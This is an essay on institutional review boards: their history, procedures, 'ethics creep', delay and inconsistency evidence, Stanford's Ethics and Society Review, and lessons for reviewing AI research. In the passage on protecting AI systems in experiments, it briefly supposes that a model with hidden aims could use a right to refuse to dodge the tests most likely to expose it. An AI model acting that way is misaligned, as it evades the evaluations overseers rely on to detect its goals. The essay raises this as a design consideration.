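# Proportionate Review of AI Research: Lessons from Institutional Review Boards

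## What is research ethics review, and who wants it for AI?

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in some countries, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Universities and hospitals run many of these boards, and commercial firms run others for a fee. They are meant to protect the people researchers experiment on, but critics complain that they now delay much harmless work and protect few people. More recently, academics, research institutes and governments have proposed comparable checks for artificial intelligence, where a few projects might contribute to a catastrophe but most could not.

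### How the boards began

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, and left their disease untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. The scandal led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which set up a national commission to work out principles for research on people. From that year, the federal health department also required informed consent and IRB review for studies it ran or funded, according to the CDC's short history *Effects on Research*.

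In 1979, the commission's Belmont Report set out three principles. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefit high. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, a question Tuskegee had made pressing. In 1991, sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which still governs most federally funded research on human subjects.

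### How an application travels through a board

The current Common Rule requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone with no other tie to the institution (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). An investigator sends the board a protocol describing what the researchers will do, whom they will recruit, and what the consent form will tell participants. What happens next depends mostly on how much risk the study carries.

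Exempt research includes ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, harmless tasks such as playing an online game, and the analysis of publicly available records, provided the study meets the conditions for its category. Exempt studies get either an administrative check or no check at all, though a few exemptions require a limited review of privacy safeguards.

Expedited review covers studies that appear on a federal list and carry no more than minimal risk, along with minor changes to approved studies. The chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can review the application without a meeting. These reviewers may approve the application or require changes, but only the full board may reject it.

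Everything else goes to full review at a convened meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor.

A study poses "minimal risk" if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers expect are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life", or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A blood pressure reading would qualify, but a trial of an untried drug would not. Many cases in between require judgment. The definition covers harm from taking part in the study, not harm from what others later do with the results.

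To approve a study, a board must find that the design minimizes risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It must also be satisfied with how subjects are chosen and give consent and, where relevant, with how their safety is monitored and their privacy protected. If the board refuses, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond. After approval, investigators must normally get the board's permission before changing the study, and the board must review riskier studies at least once a year. It can suspend research that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow one without the board's approval.

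The strongest pressure to comply with the system comes from federal funding. An institution that receives it must promise in writing to follow the rule, and a nonexempt study with federal support cannot begin until the institution certifies that a board has approved it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own IRB rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them. Many journals, especially medical ones, ask for evidence of ethics approval before they publish research on people. A privately funded researcher with no product before the FDA may face no federal requirement, although many universities have a policy of sending such work to their boards anyway.

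### Why most AI research never reaches one

Most machine learning research does not qualify for review because it has no human subjects. The eCFR defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A team that trains a model on public text and scores it on a set of programming problems has no human subjects in this sense. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that boards such as Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as outside their remit for this reason. Many of the most capable models also come from companies that spend their own money, so the government cannot require review as a condition of federal funding.

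Even when a study does involve people, the Common Rule bars the board from weighing what might happen in the long run if others put the findings to use. For example, a company might pay volunteers to plan the steps for growing a pathogen, some with a chatbot's help and some without, to learn how much the chatbot adds. A board could examine the volunteers' consent, pay and privacy, but not whether the findings might later help someone build a weapon.

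That restriction is sensible because nearly any finding could have some bad use, and a board free to speculate about all of them could block almost any study. But it also means that boards don't examine the AI harms people worry about most, which are harms to society at large. A few institutions interpret their role more broadly. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review program in 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as individuals, but Bernstein and colleagues describe that approach as rare.

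### Stanford's experiment with grant money

The best-documented attempt to fill the gap is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020. No regulation required researchers to take part, so the founders used grants as leverage. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI projects across the university, agreed to withhold funding until researchers had completed the review.

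Each applicant wrote a statement, often about a page long, to accompany the research proposal. It described the project's risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. Applicants also had to name principles for reducing those risks and show where they had applied them in the research design. The founders added this last requirement after early applicants listed risks and then dismissed them as unlikely.

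HAI judged scientific merit first and sent the panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. Panelists came from departments ranging from computer science and medicine to philosophy and anthropology. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers never saw the scores. The panel met to discuss the proposals that worried it most, and its chairs asked some of the teams for a written reply or a conversation. According to the program's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel could recommend against funding, but HAI made the final decision.

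In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its comments, and three of the seed teams went through more than one round. It eventually supported every proposal, although at least one panelist would have liked to veto several.

One large project planned AI tutoring systems for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether software that learned to maximize long-term engagement would neglect the students most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups of students, and working with experts on educational equity. A seed project on sensing stress at work raised the prospect of employer surveillance. Its researchers promised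 to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel also commented on a project on satellite-style remote sensing, which authoritarian states might use for surveillance, but didn't require a reply.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 seed proposals by theme and compared what the applicants had written with what the panel raised in its feedback.

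| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that an IRB would cover | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use (misuse of the technology) | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society generally | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found a new issue in 26 of the 35 proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a reply. A thoughtful group of academics can evidently find something to raise about most AI projects, but that doesn't mean most projects are dangerous. The founders themselves thought that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half of the proposals before any professor read them.

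Researchers mostly liked the process. Respondents from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and all were willing to submit future proposals to the ESR, though some only if they had to. Fifty-eight percent felt that it had influenced their project's design, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. Stanford reports a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. In interviews with people from 15 projects, four identified a concrete change, and one engineering team had reorganized its research around privacy. Most survey respondents also thought the panel should have the power to reject proposals, though engineers were among the more hesitant.

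The complaints are at least as useful to anyone designing a board. Several interviewees found the instructions vague, and some could not tell from the comments how serious the panel thought a problem was. After several rounds of replies, one engineer said the exchange had come to feel "a little bit like busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research. An earth scientist had a better experience. The panel asked how the team would share its sea-level findings with nearby Indigenous communities, and dropped the question after the team explained why it did not fit the physics.

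These results show that this kind of review can be quick and tolerable, but they provide much less evidence about whether it prevents harm. Everyone surveyed had a project that HAI wanted to fund and that the panel went on to support, so the survey included no one whose project had been refused. The study did not measure what researchers thought beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

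The ESR was still running in November 2024, when Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. The panel and researchers had identified bias as a risk in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Flagging misuse in that many projects does not by itself identify the few that matter most. One of those few may have been a tool for predicting the toxicity of new chemicals, which someone could also use to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. Their request prompted the ESR to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

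Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the latest call for proposals, still requires a one-page ethics statement and counts the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that 29 of 272 teams won grants in the previous round. When so few teams win, a panel that reads only the likely winners' statements has little to read, but most applicants write a statement that it never sees. The bigger limitation is that the ESR has power only over people who want Stanford's grants, which leaves out companies that train models with their own money.

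### Other proposals

Conferences have tried a lighter check when papers are submitted. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to include a statement of broader impact and asking ethics experts to review papers that technical reviewers had flagged. *Atomist or holist?*, a paper on AI ethics, lists problems with such statements, including poor guidance and an unclear purpose. Authors also write them after the work is done, which is too late to prevent any harm from the experiment itself.

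Others propose adapting the IRB itself. *Looking before we leap* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2023) summarizes a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on how ethics committees in universities and companies review AI research. The report found that many committees lack the necessary expertise and resources, and that their principles assume a closer relationship between researcher and subject than AI research usually involves. It recommends statements on societal impact, more varied membership, paid reviewers and a new set of principles, a "Belmont 2.0". Only one of its eight recommendations, review at several stages, applies specifically to high-risk research. The others would strengthen or widen review in general, and so risk what the sociologist Kevin Haggerty called ethics creep, in which review expands to new activities and becomes stricter for those it already covers.

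Governments have concentrated on finished products. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, and noting that outsiders could not tell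 which models it covered. This kind of vetting is aimed at the most powerful systems, but it happens only after a company has built the model and run its own experiments on it.

A more speculative proposal from the AI safety community is that experiments on AI systems may need something like an IRB to protect the systems themselves. This is partly in case some systems can be harmed, and partly to give future systems reason to trust human offers of cooperation. Developers might watch for signs of distress during experiments, avoid deceiving models about promised deals, or let a model refuse perhaps one experiment in a hundred. Requiring consent is difficult because a model with hidden aims could refuse the tests most likely to expose them. The proposal's advocate would accept a voluntary or in-house policy, and worries that adding bureaucracy immediately would hamper safety research.

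These schemes would protect different things, and most would cover far more research than the few projects that could contribute to mass casualties. Anyone designing a review body has to work out whether it can be strict with those few while barely burdening the rest.

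## How did review boards grow beyond their purpose?

Kevin Haggerty served on a Canadian review board for four years. In *Ethics Creep* (2004), he drew on that experience to argue that review was spreading and growing stricter.

Haggerty found both tendencies in four parts of the board's work: which projects researchers had to submit, the board's concept of harm, its demands for informed consent, and its presumption that participants would remain anonymous. A board can become stricter in all four without anyone rewriting the rules. Once it counts embarrassment as harm, an ordinary interview starts to look risky. Anonymity makes sense for hospital patients, but it hinders a historian who interviews a former minister about decisions made in office.

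Haggerty's main comparison was with journalism. A reporter and a sociologist may ask the same person the same questions, but only the sociologist needs a committee's permission. Charles Bosk and Raymond De Vries, who wanted to reform the boards rather than abolish them, thought the comparison unfair because academics are professionals and journalism is a business. Haggerty (2005), in *Accommodating Ethical Review*, answered that trained professionals usually get more discretion and that commercial pressure is a reason to watch journalists more closely. He added that the social sciences had come under review almost as an afterthought, while officials were designing a system for medicine.

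Haggerty also thought that following the rules was no longer the same as acting ethically. A board that applies the same rules to everybody can delay a harmless study for breaking one. A Canadian team that wanted to interview 15 to 20 adults recruited through several colleges spent more than five months on ethics review and submitted nine applications, according to University Affairs' *Research ethics*. Two of the colleges would not consider the application until an associate professor and a postdoctoral fellow had each completed an online ethics tutorial. The Society for Academic Freedom and Scholarship (SAFS), a Canadian campaign group, complained about boards that judged whether a study was good science and banned any mention of payment in recruitment advertisements.

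In Britain, both kinds of growth appeared in a single document. Hammersley (2010), in *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research*, examined the revised ethics framework of the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder that requires institutions seeking its money to follow the framework. Researchers had previously been able to skip the committee if their project raised no significant ethical issues. The revision exempted only research that relied entirely on public data and activities that the council did not count as research, such as audits and literary criticism. Undergraduate projects now needed review. Oversight continued after approval until researchers disseminated their results, and a study whose design would evolve needed an arrangement for continuing review, such as an advisory group. Committees also had to judge whether the topic was worthwhile and the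 design effective, though Hammersley doubted they had the expertise.

American boards began reviewing research without federal funding because universities that took federal money had to assure the government that they would protect the subjects of all their research. Hyman (2007), in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards*, reported that nearly 80% of the projects before the University of Chicago's social science board had private funding, personal funding or none at all. Many boards also insisted on reviewing exempt projects to confirm that they were exempt, which created work the exemption was meant to avoid.

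### The federal shutdowns

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their board, early American boards relied on unpaid professors, and a federal office with little money or authority mostly left them alone. A series of scandals followed. In 1996, Nicole Wan died in a University of Rochester study after accidentally receiving a lethal dose of lidocaine, an anesthetic. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found that the researchers had not fully informed him of the known risks.

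Between 1998 and 2002, the federal health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001. A broad suspension could halt studies unrelated to the original failing and put millions of dollars at risk. Inspectors focused largely on paperwork, such as whether a board had documented every step of its review. Universities responded by hiring full-time staff and compliance specialists to keep the records in order.

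The sociologist Sarah Babb argues in *Regulating Human Research* that this changed the boards' purpose. As IFP summarizes her argument, they increasingly served to protect the institution from penalties, above all the loss of its funding. Documentation displaced ethical deliberation. Boards explained little of their reasoning, and their offices filled with administrators who advanced their careers by being cautious and writing more rules.

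These precautions are defensive compliance, which protects the institution from sanction or blame whether or not it protects anyone else. They appeal to administrators because an inspector can easily check a form for a signature but can hardly measure how carefully a committee thought about a study's risks.

Hyman, a law professor, illustrates this with the death of a healthy volunteer at Johns Hopkins. Federal reviewers faulted the board for keeping inadequate minutes and for relying on subcommittees, so the full board never discussed most protocols. Hyman objects that the reviewers never asked whether better minutes or fewer subcommittees would have made any difference to the volunteer. He has a good point about the minutes. The lack of discussion seems more serious. Until June 2001, one Hopkins board met every two weeks and handled 800 new protocols a year, or about 30 per meeting, while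 also monitoring the studies it had already approved. A board with so little time for each study could easily miss a dangerous one.

Suspensions frightened American universities and made their review boards defensive, but a lawsuit or bad publicity can have a similar effect. Shore (2024), in *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity*, finds that British university committees confuse ethics with managing risk and avoiding legal liability.

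### Blame for one kind of mistake

A board can wrongly approve a study or wrongly block one. Hyman argues that a sensible system would try to minimize the combined harm from both mistakes and the burden of reviewing. Boards have little reason to do this because they get blamed only for wrongly approving studies. If an approved study goes wrong, its victims can be identified and may sue, and a close decision looks like an obvious mistake in hindsight. If a board blocks a useful study, the people it would have helped may never learn that anyone proposed it.

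A researcher knows when a board refuses or delays a good study, but has little incentive to complain. Fighting the board takes time away from research, and the same board will judge the next application. Because almost nobody pushes back, review acts like what Hyman calls a "one-way ratchet". Boards approve fewer bad studies, but they also refuse or delay more good ones.

Hyman takes an example from Henry Miller, a former official at the FDA, which faces similar incentives when it approves drugs. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approving recombinant human insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence of safety and effectiveness was compelling, but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

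The Illinois White Paper, a 2005 report on IRB "mission creep" by a group at the University of Illinois, similarly argued that fear of the one case in a thousand that might go badly distorts the review of the other 999. The fear is reasonable, since a board can't always tell beforehand which study will cause trouble. But if the board treats every study as suspect, harmless projects are delayed and the dangerous one may get no more attention than the rest.

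### Faults in the design

Hyman and Carl Schneider, another law professor, blame the system's design more than its members. Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards have great discretion, vague standards and few outside checks, so even able and conscientious members will regulate badly.

Hyman sees the growth as ordinary bureaucratic behavior. The federal government required universities to create boards without paying their full cost. The boards created forms to have something to review, then focused more and more on the forms. A board's budget leaves out much of the cost of its work, including volunteers' time and the value of research that never happens. Each board also has an effective monopoly at its institution, so a researcher who gets slow or foolish service usually can't go elsewhere.

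He lists some of the odder results. One board told a linguist to have members of a preliterate tribe read and sign a consent form. Another tried to deny a master's student her degree because she had phoned newspaper executives, without approval, to ask for publicly available printed material. Critics picked these stories for their absurdity, so the examples don't show how often boards behave this way.

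Hyman cites better evidence from a study of how boards treated politically sensitive research. The boards rejected high-quality proposals on sensitive topics as often as flawed proposals on other topics. One board turned down a study of reverse discrimination because its findings might set back affirmative action, even though the Common Rule bars boards from weighing such long-range effects.

Reforms can add to the bureaucracy. Haggerty agreed with Bosk and De Vries that board members needed more training, since many arrived without knowing the guidelines. He also agreed that researchers needed a better way to appeal, since boards sometimes contradicted each other even within one university. But compulsory training would strengthen a group of officials whose careers depend on the review system, and appeals would add another layer of procedure. Both reforms might still be worth having, but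 Haggerty argued that people who propose them should take the extra bureaucracy into account.

### Replies to the critics

Guta, Nixon and Wilson (2013) think the story of ethics creep is too simple. In *Resisting the seduction of "ethics creep"*, they compare it to what the philosopher Michel Foucault called the repressive hypothesis, the belief that power works mainly by forbidding things. They see review boards as part of a wider set of market-oriented ideas about what science is for, what counts as ethical, and how universities should produce knowledge, not as a hostile bureaucracy imposed on an otherwise free university.

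Hammersley dislikes the boards much more than Guta and colleagues do, but his explanation overlaps with theirs. He attributes the boards' growth in Britain to university managers competing for funds and to governments that preferred formal accountability to trusting professional judgment. If he is right, changing the boards alone would leave much of the pressure to expand them in place.

*In defence of governance* (Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan, 2017) argues that any general case for governing social research must first clarify society's stake in that research. Critics who weigh a board's burdens only against the injuries it prevents have already taken a position on that question.

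People also disagree about how bad the problem is. Gallagher-Mackay and colleagues surveyed 620 faculty and students in the social sciences and humanities across Canada, and 78% said that ethics review deterred them from doing research. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey. The Canadian researchers acknowledge in *Beyond protection?*, published in University Affairs, that this bias could affect their own results. IFP favors reform, but it also spoke to academics who described their boards as fast and constructive.

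It is harder still to show that review has grown. *Research ethics and collaborative research in health and social care*, a 2023 study, combined an analysis of British policies with a literature review and a focus group, and presented the results as empirical support for ethics creep. A focus group can show that researchers find review burdensome now, but it is weak evidence of how much lighter the burden used to be. Changes in the written rules, such as the British revision, are firmer evidence. University Affairs reported that Canada's national policy statement grew by nearly 25% in 2022, to 288 pages.

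Boards also help online workers who complete academic surveys for small payments, a group the critics tend to overlook. These workers have little leverage over a researcher who treats them unfairly, and for some the researcher's IRB has been the only recourse. Hyman would entirely exempt low-risk research such as surveys. A university could perhaps satisfy both the critics and the workers by keeping an office that hears complaints but no longer approving each survey in advance.

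Others have argued that the boards' definition of a human subject is too narrow. The Culture Digitally essay *When Science, Customer Service, and Human Subjects Research Collide. Now What?* (2014) urged data scientists to accept that they were doing human subjects research, whether they worked in universities or companies. They had treated the internet as text to collect and mine, and assumed that protecting users' privacy was enough. But they could not know what people had meant researchers to see unless they asked them.

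### De-identified data at the University of Washington

A recent change at the University of Washington shows how hard it can be to tell creep from a sensible response to new technology. Researchers often remove names and other identifying details from medical records before analyzing them. Data that can't readily be traced to a person generally fall outside the Common Rule, so a team training an AI system on such records might not have needed a board's approval. In guidance that took effect on August 29, 2025, the university announced that it had revised its interpretation of "human subject". Some AI research on de-identified data now needs review because AI may make it possible to identify the people behind the data.

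The guidance applies to projects led by School of Medicine investigators that either recruit patients from UW Medicine, the university's health system, or use its data. Researchers must complete an additional form on AI. The board reviews one stage of development at a time, so a team needs a new application or an amendment before it moves to the next.

| Stage | What researchers do | Usual review |
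|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Explore data and build early algorithms, with no effect on patients' care | Expedited |
| Translation | Test performance and identify risks, still with no effect on care | Expedited |
| Deployment | Try a validated system in a setting where it may affect care | More likely to go to the full board |

This is outward growth, but there is a good case for it. If better software can identify people in records that used to be anonymous, those people face a risk that the Common Rule was always meant to address. The rule directs federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. The university has also limited the change to one part of its research and kept most early work out of full review.

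The accompanying questions are harder to justify. A project reviewed because of re-identification risk must also fill out a form that covers accuracy, bias and explainability, though the relevant questions vary by stage. These issues matter much more when a system will advise doctors than when a researcher is exploring old records and no patient will be affected. The guidance also covers some uses of AI for routine tasks such as transcription, unless the tool is already approved for that purpose within UW Medicine. The wider definition therefore looks like a justified response to a new risk, but some of the accompanying requirements look like mission creep. Evidence about how often people re-identify such data, and whether board review makes this rarer, could change that judgment in either direction.

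### What an AI board would inherit

A board that reviewed AI research would almost certainly also be blamed more for approving harmful research than for delaying harmless research, and some of that imbalance would be justified for work on catastrophic risks. Hyman sees no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other "as long as the harms are symmetrical", but they would not be if one mistake delayed a paper and the other contributed to mass casualties. It would be a problem if reviewers were just as afraid of approving a study of chatbots in classrooms.

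Reviewers would also stretch vague terms. "Misuse" and "harm to society" can be interpreted at least as broadly as "harm" to a research subject, and Stanford's panel raised something new about most of the small AI projects it read. Inspectors would again find it easier to check that a lab had filed a risk assessment than to check whether it was right. If the board employed permanent staff, some of them would build careers on writing and enforcing its rules.

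Researchers' silence might carry over only partly to AI research. A graduate student who needs the board's approval again next year has good reason to keep quiet, and so does a small company. The largest AI developers have lawyers and access to politicians, and could fight decisions they disliked. Rules might then tighten most for the people least able to resist them, even if others do more dangerous work.

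The threat of losing federal grants is more specific to universities, and so is the way boards spread from funded to unfunded research. Britain's experience suggests that boards can grow without American-style shutdowns, but Hammersley's account still begins with a funder setting conditions. To reach companies that fund their own research, an AI regulator would need some other source of power, such as control over licenses or government contracts. If it could halt all of a company's research over missing records, the company would have the same reason for defensive compliance that American universities had after 1998. A regulator that could stop only the project at fault would create much less pressure to document everything else.

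## What does review cost, and what does it prevent?

For decades, researchers have measured how long board review takes, but hardly anyone has measured how much harm it prevents. Critics can therefore give rough numbers for the delays, while defenders rely mostly on history to argue that review prevents harm.

### Delay and inconsistency

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, looked for every study with primary data on the time and money review takes and the limits it places on the scope of research, and found 52. They called these demands burdensome only if they added nothing to participants' protection. Some boards worked much more efficiently than others. Some delayed the start of projects, and boards that received identical protocols sometimes demanded different or even conflicting changes.

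Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden was real but the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. They made an exception for multi-site research, where separate review by each local board was likely to be burdensome. IFP cites the same 52 studies in arguing that boards impose "substantial and uneven burdens", but the studies are much better evidence that the burdens are uneven than that they are substantial.

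*Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 263 boards about the years 2017 and 2018. When a study needed full review, university boards took about 44 days on average to approve it and government boards about 25, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO also asked a few boards directly. Two independent boards reported about three weeks, and two boards attached to institutions about 18 weeks. Four boards can't represent the whole country, but the experts GAO interviewed plausibly attributed the gap to institutions' boards meeting less often and relying on unpaid members with other jobs.

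IFP bases its comparison on a study of one Veterans Affairs medical center between 2009 and 2011. It treats that hospital's review times as representative because academics said so in informal conversations, which is weak support for a national claim. The figures also predate the revised Common Rule, which exempted more kinds of research.

Simple projects can also wait far longer than average. At one academic medical institution, expedited review took 51 days on average and full review took 60, according to *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research*. The longest expedited review took 341 days, compared with 211 for the longest full-board review. A lighter tier evidently saves researchers little time if applications sit in the same queue.

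Boards can move faster. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that during the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee took about six working days on average to reach a first decision and 15 to give final approval. Even studies that went to the full committee averaged only 19. An ordinary board might not match that pace without the attention an epidemic brings, but careful review does not have to take months.

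Sending the same study to many boards gives the clearest evidence of inconsistency. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a hospital quality-improvement project through 14 boards. Twelve gave it expedited review and two sent it to the full board. Eleven sites had to document participants' consent and three did not. Investigators took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and approval took another 14 days on average, so measuring only from submission would have missed about three-quarters of the total time. Patel and colleagues suspected that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules had delayed the investigators.

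Some disagreement is legitimate, since reasonable boards may give different weight to consent, benefit and fairness, as SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health department on protecting research subjects, points out. This could explain why two boards want different consent forms, but it does less to explain why two boards took a project to a full meeting when twelve others handled it without one. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* describes a 2001 test by Plous and Herzog in which committees that review animal experiments did even worse. When a second committee judged the same protocols, the two agreed no more often than chance would predict. This shows that one committee's verdict can reveal little about a project, though the result may not carry over to IRBs because animal committees apply different rules.

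The most striking reports of delay are anecdotes. IFP describes a rare-disease study that took 2.5 years to approve, although it used only samples already stored in a biobank. The university required the investigators to work through a staff "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft and then relayed contradictory edits back and forth. IFP later described the project to an independent board, which thought it would almost certainly have been exempt, with a fee of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days. The board judged a description, not a real application, and IFP chose the case because it was so bad.

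*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) also relies on cases to argue that the costs of review now far outweigh the benefits. Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-imaging experiment while his students watched. The board asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" and approved the study only after the semester had ended. Such cases are good evidence that boards can lose sight of their purpose, but they can't show how often this happens or what boards achieve the rest of the time.

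### Did a consent form cost 6,000 lives?

Delay does the most harm when the research would save lives. ISIS-2, a 16-country trial published in 1988, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in people having heart attacks. Together, the drugs nearly halved deaths. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who once served on Stanford's review board, estimates that overzealous oversight of the trial led to 6,000 deaths, according to Strahan's (2023) review of Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill*.

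In Whitney's account, British doctors could use common sense when asking for consent. Harvard's board required a four-page form that listed every possible risk, including the taste of the aspirin, and patients had to sign it while having a heart attack. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients about a hundred times more slowly than Britain, so the trial finished late.

An estimate like Whitney's multiplies three quantities, each of which involves an assumption: the length of the delay, the number of extra patients who would have received the drugs each month once the results were out, and the reduction in each patient's risk of dying.

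The first is that the consent rules caused the whole delay. American and British hospitals differed in other ways that might have affected recruitment. Accounts of the book also differ on the length of the delay, which Strahan puts at over a year and another summary at six months. Six thousand deaths would mean 1,000 a month over six months, but fewer than 500 a month over more than a year.

The estimate also assumes that doctors would have changed their practice earlier by the full length of the delay. This could hold even if doctors adopted the drugs slowly, since a gradual change that starts six months sooner also finishes six months sooner. But some doctors already used the drugs, and others might have been waiting for different evidence or new guidelines, in which case the estimate would be too high.

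The reduction in risk is the most reliable of the three because the trial measured it. It is also why people remember ISIS-2. The treatment worked very well against a very common cause of death, while many trials test treatments that turn out not to help, so it would be a mistake to multiply 6,000 by the number of trials that boards have delayed.

The number of deaths caused by the review of ISIS-2 is probably not close to zero, and "thousands" is plausible. But the harm came mostly from the consent form rather than from waiting for a decision, so a one-page form might have saved most of those lives without abolishing the board.

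One rough calculation based on Whitney's book extends the argument to the whole system. Whitney could find five people who had died unexpectedly in research over 25 years, or about two per decade. The calculation compares these deaths with 10,000 to 100,000 American deaths a year from delayed research, plus $1.6 billion a year in administration and added study costs. It describes the estimate of deaths from delay as a low-confidence guess.

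The guess draws on ISIS-2, on the belief that boards blocked trials that would have infected volunteers to test COVID vaccines, and on an Australian estimate that delays to cancer trials killed 60 people a year. The United States has about 13 times as many people as Australia, so the same rate would produce roughly 800 deaths. Review of all other research would have to cause more than ten times as many deaths to reach the bottom of the range. That could be true if a few delays were as deadly as the one to ISIS-2, but nobody has counted such delays.

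The estimate of what review prevents has a more basic problem, which is that the five deaths happened while boards were reviewing research, so they are harms that review failed to stop. Estimating how many deaths it did stop would require knowing how many people would have died without it. Whitney found no clear sign that such deaths were more common before the federal shutdowns of 1998, which is a reasonable argument against the stricter enforcement that followed. But this is little evidence about whether boards are better than nothing, because boards existed before 1998 too. Counting deaths also leaves out people whom researchers injured, deceived or used without their consent.

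### The missing evidence on benefits

Whitney calls the subject a "largely data-free zone". No national database records the proposals that boards have rejected as abusive, and he knows of no individual board that counts them.

GAO found that neither the FDA nor the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had assessed how well the boards they oversee protect people. Both agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations, but OHRP completed only about seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 a year. The FDA's warning letters most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which a board could correct without protecting anyone better.

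GAO acknowledged that it is hard to measure how well boards protect participants. No validated measure exists, and a board is only one of several safeguards, alongside the investigator, the sponsor and the institution. When officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of the medical problems participants suffered, but dropped the idea after commenters questioned whether figures from such different studies would be meaningful.

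GAO recommended that the health department bring experts together to find measures of effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate. The department held public meetings, and its advisers proposed more inspections, better tools and research funding. GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented, although the department adopted no new measures. The department's inspector general had asked for work on such measures in 1998.

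Much of the benefit of review would not appear even in careful records. A researcher who expects a board to refuse a dangerous study may never propose it, or may remove the worst part before applying, so that the board sees a safe application and approves it. A board that rejects almost nothing could therefore be useless, or it could be so effective that nobody submits anything bad. Stanford's panel eventually supported every proposal in its first year, which is consistent with either explanation.

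Harm that does occur is also hard to interpret. The SUPPORT trial compared two levels of oxygen for premature babies, both within the accepted guidelines. Babies on the lower level had less eye disease but died more often. OHRP faulted the lead university's board for approving consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, GAO reports. According to Strahan, babies in both groups survived at higher rates than babies outside the study. This does not prove that taking part helped, because babies outside the trial may have differed from those in it. But a system that scored boards by deaths in approved studies would have counted SUPPORT as a serious failure.

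Defenders of review boards infer their benefit from what happened before boards existed. According to the Cato Institute's account of the dispute, they cite Tuskegee and the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg trials. Whitney also accepts that early researchers needed oversight. His examples include a study begun in the 1950s at Willowbrook, where researchers gave hepatitis to severely disabled children living in the institution, and another in which doctors injected patients with live cancer cells after telling them only that it was a test of their immune systems. Almost any modern board would refuse such studies, and they would shock most researchers too.

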